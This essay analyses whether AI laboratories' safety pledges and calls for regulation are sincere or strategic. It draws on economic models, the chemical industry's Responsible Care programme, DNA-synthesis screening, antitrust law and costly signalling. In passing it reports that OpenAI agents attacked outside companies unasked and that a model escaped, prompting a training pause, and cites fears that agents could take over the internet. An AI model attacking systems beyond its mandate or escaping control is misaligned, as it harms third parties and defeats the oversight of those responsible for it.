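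It can also matter what the government does next. In a model by Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, a regulator who sees a firm restrain itself tries less hard to get a law passed, because there is less left to gain. If a law is the regulator's only option, society still comes out ahead. But if the regulator can settle for a negotiated agreement, the threat of a law is what extracts concessions from the firm, and the firm's earlier restraint has weakened that threat. Society then ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing beforehand. The AI laboratories published their own safety frameworks first and signed the White House accord later, which is the less favourable sequence. (An earlier model, in which the government tried to legislate first and offered a subsidised agreement only if that failed, gave the opposite result.)

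### Toxic chemicals and conservation groups

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on 17 toxic chemicals. From 1987, American factories had to report how much of these they released, but no regulation required them to release less. Releases fell by 40% over the next five years anyway.

If companies were cutting pollution to forestall laws, they should have cut it most where laws were most likely. Maxwell and colleagues measured that threat by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, which averaged 2.2 people per 1,000 residents across the states. Because pollution might itself affect who lives in a state and joins such groups, they used the membership predicted from a state's education, voting and other characteristics. For each additional member per 1,000 residents, factories released less pollution per dollar of goods, by about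 5% of the average amount. This effect is modest, since the general downward trend reduced pollution by more than that every year.

They also point to a government programme that began in 1991, which asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals voluntarily and may have been a sign of regulation to come. Those releases fell by 42% in three years, while releases of the other chemicals that factories had to report fell by 22%.

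All of this is what we would expect from companies trying to forestall stricter laws, but a company that cared only about its reputation would have behaved in much the same way. Besides lobbying for laws, conservationists buy products, own shares and complain to plant managers. When the government published the first emissions figures in 1989, the polluters' share prices fell, and the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

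### Do pledges change people's minds?

A modest pledge can forestall a law only if it makes people less keen on one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary effort by the industry and asked again. The descriptions varied in whether the companies promised packaging with 70% or 30% recycled content, and whether all or only half of the companies took part.

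Fairly modest voluntary efforts reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was largest when the whole industry took part. Malhotra (2019) illustrates the size of the effect with simulations of the political contest. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases without any voluntary effort, 16% when every company made the weaker promise, and 4% when every company made the stronger one. The weaker promise therefore reduced their win rate by 52 percentage points, and strengthening it reduced the rate by only another 12.

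These figures probably overstate what a pledge can do in practice. The participants answered right after reading about the industry's effort in a survey, whereas real campaigners would have had months to tell them that 30% was feeble. But the views of activists and officials also shifted, and they should be harder to impress than most people.

The results suggest that a lone pledge, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, is a poor way to forestall a law, and that a joint promise by most of the leading companies, like the White House accord, works much better. We can infer little from this about why the companies signed the accord, because a sincere firm would also prefer a joint promise.

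### Pledging in order to get off lightly

A firm that cannot prevent a law may still hope for lenient treatment under it. In a model by the economist Anthony Heyes, firms that would find a law expensive to obey restrain themselves before it is passed. The regulator takes their restraint as a sign of high costs and is less strict with them later.

The firms for which restraint is most expensive can be the most willing to adopt it early, because they also have the most to gain from leniency. Suppose that early restraint costs a high-cost firm 12 and a low-cost firm 6, while lenient treatment would save the high-cost firm 30 and the low-cost firm 5. Only the high-cost firm gains by restraining itself, so a regulator who sees a firm do so can correctly infer that its costs are high. Once the lenient rule is in place, the firm no longer needs to influence the regulator, and its conduct may get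 worse.

A pledge can therefore indicate that a firm finds restraint difficult. In Denicolò's model of overcompliance, it usually indicates that the firm finds restraint easy. The firm's later requests help to show which is true, because the firm in Denicolò's model wants a strict rule for everyone, while the firm in Heyes's wants a mild one for itself. A laboratory of the kind Heyes describes might delay a model by six weeks, then tell Congress that the delay hurt it so much that the law should not require three months. Amodei asks for a longer delay than Anthropic already observes, so at least on that point he is not claiming hardship.

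### Looking responsible

Firms also aim pledges at people who have no say over the law. Customers can leave, campaigners can organise a boycott, and employees can resign or refuse to join. Amodei relies on pressure from employees when he uses Anthropic's recruits to spread its practices to other companies.

It is unclear how much customers care. Malhotra cites evidence that they mostly look at prices. Egorov and Harstad argue in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that boycotts can still matter. In their model, if no government is likely to act, a firm restrains itself under pressure from activists, who are better off as a result. If a government might act, the firm restrains itself to prevent regulation, and activists continue a boycott partly to make regulation more likely. These two motives for restraint are hard to separate in practice, because the same campaign can threaten a firm's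 sales and make a law more likely.

Companies in the same industry often share a reputation. Nash studied environmental codes written by American trade associations and found that the codes appeared only in industries that people thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A careful company in such an industry suffers for what the others do, so it has a reason to want all of them to promise to do better.

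Critics of technology firms call cynical pledges "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, because the company advertises its principles instead of changing what it does. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who helped draft the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, used the term for debates about ethics that companies encourage in order to delay regulation. People more often use it loosely, for companies that advertise their principles just to be liked.

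AI companies are also accused of advertising their products by warning people about them. This accusation goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable prose. The company held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released increasingly large versions over the next nine months and the full one in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and the claim of danger did make the model more newsworthy.

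Critics made the same charge in 2026, when Anthropic's planned share sale put more money at stake. Investors who hear that a model is too dangerous to release may reasonably conclude that it is very powerful.

A company that wanted only to advertise would have safer ways to do it than warning about its own products. A hospital or a bank may not want to buy from a supplier whose chief executive talks about catastrophe. Lawyers can also quote such statements in court, as the nonprofits that sued the leading laboratories in November 2026 did. For a company trying to forestall a law, warnings are nearly the worst thing to publish. Part of the expense of campaigning for a law is finding out what the danger is, and an executive who announces it does some of that work for the campaigners.

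The accusation is more plausible when the warning is about a model that does not exist yet. Customers who hear that a future model may be dangerous can keep using the current one without worrying, and may be impressed by the company that makes it. The accusation is also more plausible when caution costs the company little. GPT-2 was a research project, not a product, so OpenAI lost no sales by releasing it slowly. However, the lack of misuse in 2019 does not show that OpenAI was insincere, because it had to decide how to release the model before anyone knew how people would use it.

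### What happened when the chemical industry made a pledge

The American chemical industry provides unusually good evidence on whether firms that make a pledge behave better than firms that do not, whatever their motive for making it. Some companies joined a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, others did not, and all but the smallest had to report their emissions.

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, and required all its members to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, and the codes contained more than 100 management practices in total. The pollution code required members to reduce pollution continually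 but set no target amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies in the programme were dirtier than their peers when it began and then improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less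 than 2.

The programme may not have caused its members' slow progress, because the companies that joined might have been the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap could have been due to chance. They conclude with some confidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and much more tentatively that it slowed that improvement.

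Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this problem using 3,278 plants and data up to 2001. They looked for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to a given plant's pollution. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, making it cheaper for Dow to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey would not directly affect pollution there. Using this method, they estimate that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so this increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of reductions.

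The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no change on average in pollution relative to a plant's size, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution in only some of its calculations. The method would also give a wrong estimate if what Dow learned in New Jersey helped it reduce pollution in Louisiana. But neither version found the reduction the programme promised.

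A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution by reducing the pressure on companies. King and Lenox suggest that membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones, and that a company that had an accident could point out that it had followed accepted practice. With less pressure on them, some members made less effort. Maxwell and colleagues mention that one member, Union Carbide, cited the programme as a reason for refusing to adopt stricter standards.

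The codes covered more than emissions, and members may have done better in other areas. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's work on accidents was more favourable to the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the industry's losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The difference makes sense, because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, but for little of the harm from its legal emissions.

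If Responsible Care was an attempt to forestall regulation, it did not succeed for long. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Without the programme, the laws might have come sooner or been stricter.

The association overhauled the programme in 2002. The industry answered its critics by saying that it had replaced the old codes and introduced outside checks on security (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association also required independent auditors to certify each member's management system, though the auditors did not hold members to any particular level of emissions. Vidovic and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that certification reduced emissions at members' plants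 compared with other plants. Members still polluted more than non-members, and their emissions did not begin to fall faster.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to check one another's safety. According to one detailed account, the institute has greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It deals with far fewer companies, and they compete less, but it also has the backing of a federal regulator. The institute has twice given that regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such regulator to turn to, and its members would not have wanted one if they were hoping to avoid stricter laws.

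## The case that firms are sincere and cannot slow down alone

A firm may ask for a law because it sincerely wants to hold back but would fall behind its competitors if it did so alone. This is a collective action problem, in which every firm would gain if all of them held back.

### The laboratories' reasons

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made this argument in a short public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which their systems could improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. Slowing down might therefore become necessary, but "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from doing so alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared and later 1,171. It asks the American government to help develop the means of slowing down, but it does not yet ask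 anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

The letter is better treated as something the companies and their staff agreed on than as a protest by employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The distinction matters because employees might seem more believable than their employers, who have lobbyists. Some signatories added comments that were blunter than the letter itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

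In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about slowing down. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks the time would be useful because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

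He thinks companies must coordinate to get that time, and that developers can then do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sympathetic readers will take this as a realistic account of what companies can agree to, though others will notice that he treats Anthropic's commercial advantage as something to protect.

In OpenAI's memo of November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman also argue that careful companies would fall behind without shared standards. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their further worry that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had given it exactly the right goals. Better safety research might not solve that problem. But Altman and Brockman also credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice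 and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They want the race to continue within limits, and Faisal notes that they do not mention government, whereas Amodei asks for a law.

### A game with two laboratories

Whether two laboratories need a law to slow down depends on what each would gain by racing while the other slowed down. Suppose each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The first two rows of the table show one laboratory's payoffs, and the other rows show two ways of changing the game.

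| | If the other slows | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth only 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the original game, each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem.

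Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on racing. Slowing is then better whatever the other laboratory does, so both slow and each gets 3. (Any penalty greater than 1 would work.) Both laboratories should welcome this law even though it punishes what each of them is doing. A firm can therefore be sincere in asking the government to punish racing while it races itself. Its failure to slow down without the other does not prove that it doesn't want to slow down. But a firm could ask for the same law for other reasons, so this argument does not prove that the firm is sincere.

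In the last row there is no penalty, but racing alone is worth only 2. A laboratory now prefers to slow if the other slows and to race if the other races. If each can verify that the other is slowing, both will slow even without a penalty. Without verification, a laboratory should slow if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to slow.

A laboratory might gain less from racing while its rivals slow down than from slowing down with them. The winner of an ordinary commercial race gets most of the customers, but a laboratory should value winning less if it thinks the race could end in a catastrophe that would harm its own staff and owners along with everyone else. So the more worried all the laboratories are, the less they should need a law and the more they should want a way to check on one another.

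Anthropic has described itself as a laboratory of this kind. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a June 2026 statement by Anthropic's research institute that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. One possible reason for Anthropic to want a law as well is that it does not believe its competitors feel the same way. If racing alone is worth 2 to Anthropic but 4 to a competitor, the competitor will race whatever Anthropic does, and Anthropic's best response is to race as well. Verification would only confirm that the competitor was racing, but a legal penalty would still deter it.

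Much depends on what a laboratory believes about its competitors, and it may have reasons to believe the worst. Zarkesh (2026) argues this from experience in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned about three months before he wrote the letter. He thinks the company began with a sincere purpose and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But Anthropic justifies building more capable models partly by saying it cannot trust others to lead. If it took a kinder view of OpenAI, its own speed would be harder to defend. Zarkesh saw this as an incentive to remain pessimistic, and he says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

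He welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish measurements of how well its models predict text, which laboratories normally keep secret, because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. A firm that wanted mutual verification might well begin this way. However, Faisal points out that outsiders cannot check the figures because they come from OpenAI's private code.

### Promises with a penalty attached

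Laboratories might be able to impose the penalty themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a model in which two teams race over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a team can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and work faster. A team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. If the teams finish together, they split the prize.

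Suppose skipping precautions makes a team *s* times as fast and brings a probability *r* of disaster. Two careless teams reach the prize *s* times sooner than two careful ones but keep it with probability 1 − *r*. When the prize is much larger than any other gain, both teams therefore do better if both are careful, provided *r* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team that races against a careful one takes the whole prize. In the model, teams copy whoever is doing well, so carelessness tends to spread unless *r* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless teams are 50% faster, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two thresholds, both teams would be better off careful, but they tend to end up careless.

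Han and colleagues then let the teams promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. If one team breaks it, the other can punish that team by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the punisher somewhat. A team that refuses to promise can be as careless as it likes without being punished.

In the lower part of the troublesome range, the most successful strategy is to make the promise, keep it if the other team has promised too, punish cheats, and race if there is no agreement. This is roughly what the laboratories say they would do. Closer to the upper threshold, teams that simply take precautions do best. Below 33%, teams stay out of agreements and race, which in this model is better for both. Punishing all carelessness there, even by teams that made no promise, can discourage risk-taking too much. The results are similar if an outside institution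 does the punishing, but weaker if it punishes more gently. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

Some of the assumptions are optimistic. One is that teams always find out when a partner breaks its promise, but a laboratory might train a model in secret. Another is that teams can slow a cheat down. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the promises, but a contract that punishes a competitor for developing its product too quickly could be illegal.

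The model's most serious limit is its assumption that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. Under that assumption, a 30% chance of disaster is a good gamble if taking it makes teams 50% faster. If a disaster would also harm millions of people outside the race, letting teams opt out of safety is much harder to defend. The model offers some support for pledges with sanctions, but hardly any for leaving reckless teams alone.

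### Companies that make DNA to order

DNA manufacturers, for example, restrained themselves for years and then asked for a law. Researchers send these companies a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post, so somebody might order parts of a deadly virus. In 2009 several large manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who their customers are. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

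The members pay for screening themselves. Their software flags many harmless genes that resemble dangerous ones, so a biologist has to examine the order while the customer waits. DNA has become much cheaper to make but a biologist's time has not, so screening takes up a larger share of the price. A company that does not screen can charge less and deliver sooner. It can also sell to customers the others turn away, which defeats much of the purpose of screening. Companies that screen therefore have a straightforward reason to ask governments to require it of everyone, and some have done so.

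Governments have moved slowly. American guidance on screening, first issued in 2010, was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to make manufacturers screen. The European Commission had proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

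Self-interest could also explain why these companies asked for a law, since it would add little to the costs of firms that already screen, while their competitors would have to start. But the firms had been paying for screening since 2009, which would have been an expensive way to gain an advantage over competitors. Non-profit groups also give screening software away, so competitors could comply fairly cheaply and the law would be unlikely to drive them out of business.

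The comparison with AI laboratories is imperfect, because a DNA company that screens can still sell nearly everything it makes, while a laboratory that slows down gives up some of the progress on which it competes. The laboratory therefore has a better excuse for waiting until others act, but outsiders also have less evidence to judge whether it is sincere.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

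Even if the laboratories all want to slow down, antitrust law may keep them from signing a contract to do so instead of waiting for Congress. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated pause as one of these.

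The legal risk depends on how the laboratories arrange the pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no laboratory can count on the others to pause. A formal agreement carries the most risk. A middle option is for each laboratory to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and tell developers when to stop. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that an agreement existed.

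Laboratories that agreed to pause together might not be able to defend themselves in an antitrust case by showing that the pause made people safer. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, it argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and could owe three times the damages if it lost. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of such cases may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Amodei also calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

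Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks in September, reply that an exemption would license a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, because cartel members face a collective action problem too. Each earns more if all of them hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. Like sincere laboratories, they would want verification, penalties and permission from the government. Unlike a cartel, an agreement to slow down for safety might prevent a disaster, even if it also left customers somewhat worse off.

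Felstead accepts much of this criticism. He opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could also explain how they would treat cooperation on safety. He considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop at certain thresholds, they would be obeying it rather than conspiring, and Congress would choose the thresholds instead of the companies. Both sincere laboratories and critics of a cartel therefore have reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

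### Spending a lead

A laboratory that slows alone gets nothing in the two-laboratory game, but one with a lead would do better. If it is three months ahead, it could delay its next model by two months and still release it first. Or it could work at 80% of its competitors' speed for 15 months before they caught up. The argument from competition excuses a laboratory from slowing down only if doing so would put it behind.

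Defenders of the laboratories can reply that leads are hard to measure when competitors keep their best models private. A company that slows down will also eventually use up its lead, without delaying its competitors. Anthropic's institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wants. Amodei adds that a company that gives up first place loses some of its power to improve the others' behaviour.

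These are good reasons to think that one company cannot slow the whole industry, but weaker reasons for it not to use its lead to make its own models safer. The laboratories seem to accept this up to a point. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training after a model escaped. Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and hoped others would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Zarkesh, inside the company, was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can make real sacrifices while avoiding any that would lose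 it first place.

### China

American laboratories also point to competition from China. Axios reports a fear among laboratories and policymakers that China would take the lead if America slowed down alone. But this argument can be used to justify any pace, since one can say that America cannot slow down if China is close behind, must protect its lead if China is far behind, and must catch up if China is ahead.

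The argument is useful only if it includes a number for how large a lead America needs. Someone who thinks America must stay six months ahead, and that it is now nine months ahead, should accept a three-month delay. Amodei's version is more restrained than most, because he thinks the danger from authoritarian states rules out stopping but not slowing down. He also supports controls on exports to China, which could allow a slower pace by keeping the lead large.

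China's AI progress may also depend partly on America's. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated Chinese laboratories through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that he is right, an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese laboratories could still do their own research, so this answers only part of the worry.

No American law can penalise a laboratory in China for racing, and no world government exists to do it. The two countries could slow down together only if each preferred that to racing alone and could check on the other. The employees' letter fits this problem quite well, since it asks for an international effort to develop the technical means of pacing, presumably including ways for countries to check on each other.

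### Who should set the terms

Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but denies that it entitles the AI industry to design its own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that its leaders will revise any proposals that get in the company's way. He also argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he is "not worried enough to delay going public".

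Karpf's most concrete objection is to the embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every laboratory. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the laboratory's own employees, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there and may not want to offend a future employer.

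Amodei can answer part of this. He asks governments to require evaluators at other companies, so he is not relying on goodwill alone. Legislators would also write worse rules if they ignored what companies know about their own models. But they can take evidence from a company without letting it choose the remedy. For example, they could have a public agency hire and pay the evaluators, which would meet much of Karpf's objection.

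The two-laboratory game gives Karpf some support. It shows that both laboratories could want a penalty for racing, but not that they would agree on what counts as racing. Zarkesh expects each laboratory's view of the rules to reflect its competitive interests to some degree, and thinks that even Anthropic may struggle to separate its honest objections to a rule from its commercial ones. The game also includes only the laboratories' payoffs. Slowing down together is the best joint outcome for them, but even if they are sincere, the public might prefer a much slower pace than either would choose.

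## What evidence could tell the motives apart

A firm may ask for regulation because it wants to burden its rivals, hopes to avoid a strict law or is sincerely worried. Asking is about equally easy whatever the motive, which makes the request cheap talk. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an expert gives free advice to someone who must make a decision. The closer their interests are, the more detail the expert can credibly convey, and the listener should ignore the expert altogether only when their interests are far apart. A laboratory and a government both want to avoid a catastrophe, so the government can learn something from a warning that a model is dangerous. Their interests differ more over who should pay to prevent one, so the laboratory's advice on which law to pass deserves less trust.

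Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can persuade people when words cannot. Suppose employers cannot tell which applicants are able, but will pay graduates 100 more over their careers. A degree costs an able student 60 in fees and effort, and a less able student 120. Only the able students enrol, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing. If a degree cost every student 90, they would all enrol and employers would learn nothing from it. The difference in cost between the two kinds of sender is therefore what makes a signal informative.

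### How much a request is worth

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a firm's request for rules reveals about its motive. In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, half are sincere and half are strategic, meaning that they want either to burden rivals or to avoid a stricter law. If 90% of the sincere firms and 70% of the strategic ones ask for rules, then 90 sincere firms and 70 strategic firms ask, so about 56% of those asking are sincere. In this example, a request raises the probability that a firm is sincere only from 50% to 56%.

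Now suppose that 60% of sincere firms would make a large sacrifice, such as halting work on a profitable product, but only 10% of strategic firms would. Among the firms that asked for restrictions, 54 sincere ones and 7 strategic ones make the sacrifice, so the chance that a firm that does both is sincere rises to about 89%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of sincerity by the rate among sincere firms divided by the rate among strategic firms, which is 90/70 for the request and 60/10 for the sacrifice.

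These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often strategic firms make sacrifices, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Someone who initially thinks only one firm in five is sincere would end at 66% instead of 89%. If strategic firms notice that the sacrifice impresses people, and 30% of them start making it, the 89% falls to 72%. Giving up nothing is evidence against sincerity, but not proof. In the original example, a firm that asks for rules and gives up nothing is still 36% likely to be sincere, because 40% of sincere firms do the same.

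Treating all strategic firms as one group hides a difference in their motives. A firm that hopes to avoid a law has less reason to ask for one than a firm that wants a law to burden its rivals. A request for a strict law is therefore some evidence that a firm isn't trying to avoid a law, but hardly any evidence that it isn't trying to burden its rivals.

### Four ways a signal can carry a cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costly signals into four types, by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. Quek was writing about governments that threaten war. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI.

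**Tying hands** means making a promise that carries a penalty only if it is broken. In September 2026, after Amodei had pledged that Anthropic would take in outside evaluators, Sam Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs a competing laboratory, offered three words of support for a slowdown, according to International Business Times UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026). If OpenAI turned evaluators away, its own employees could hold the promise against it, while Musk's critics have very little to hold against him. But the penalty is mostly embarrassment, so it deters a firm only if the people it has disappointed can do something about it.

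**Sunk costs** are costs that the sender pays at once and cannot recover, whatever it does next. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities, risks and test results) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was not releasing to the public. *The Deferral Trap* calls this unusual. Anthropic cannot recover the staff time spent on the tests and the report. But a company of its size can easily afford a long document, and potential customers could also learn from this one how capable the model was.

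**Instalment costs** fall due in the future. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Keeping Mythos Preview off the market was an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible sales for as long as it continued. Bau (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, which felt like "theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Anthropic did not give up all the model's benefits, because it let selected partners use it. A laboratory has given up only one day of possible sales on the day it announces that it is withholding a model, and Quek points out that a sender can sometimes stop paying the instalments, in which case it needs a binding promise to make the remaining ones believable.

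**Reducible costs** are costs that the sender pays now and partly recovers later if it keeps its word. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but would lose less in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. CSET's example from AI is investment in models whose inner workings people can inspect, and Anthropic has long had a research team in this field. A laboratory that means to check its models carefully will recover some of that money through easier checks, while one that plans to skimp on checks will recover less. But a laboratory that wants a law to burden its rivals would also recover the money once the law required everyone to make such checks, so this spending doesn't tell the two motives apart. The firm in Denicolò's model that adopts clean technology early is in this position.

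Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each kind made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. These results show what people believe, which may not be true. A firm that wanted to look trustworthy at low cost might do well to choose a reducible one.

A sacrifice may even attract mainly the wrong firms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that sunk costs work badly, because an aggressive state gains more from reassuring others than a peaceful one does, and so will sacrifice at least as much. The same can happen with firms, as in Heyes's model of firms that restrain themselves to win leniency. A laboratory that plans to escape regulation and then race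 ahead may sacrifice more for a reputation for caution than one that will actually be cautious.

Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties that apply to laboratories as well as states. A penalty that deters a laboratory today may look trivial once its models are worth far more, and the people who made a promise may change their minds or leave. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. A laboratory could similarly deposit a large sum with a third party. The deposit would have to grow with the value of breaking the promise, and someone outside the laboratory would have to decide whether it had broken its promise.

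### The comparison that angered OpenAI's chief executive

*Decoding Intentions* also compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card describing GPT-4's risks alongside the model in March 2023. The report judged the card did not work well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The report classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*).

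Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That would be an enormous sacrifice, but it is good evidence of Anthropic's motives only to the extent that Anthropic expected it. ChatGPT's popularity surprised most of the industry. Giving up a market that a company expects to be small is weaker evidence of its motives than knowingly giving up a huge one, even if the eventual loss is the same.

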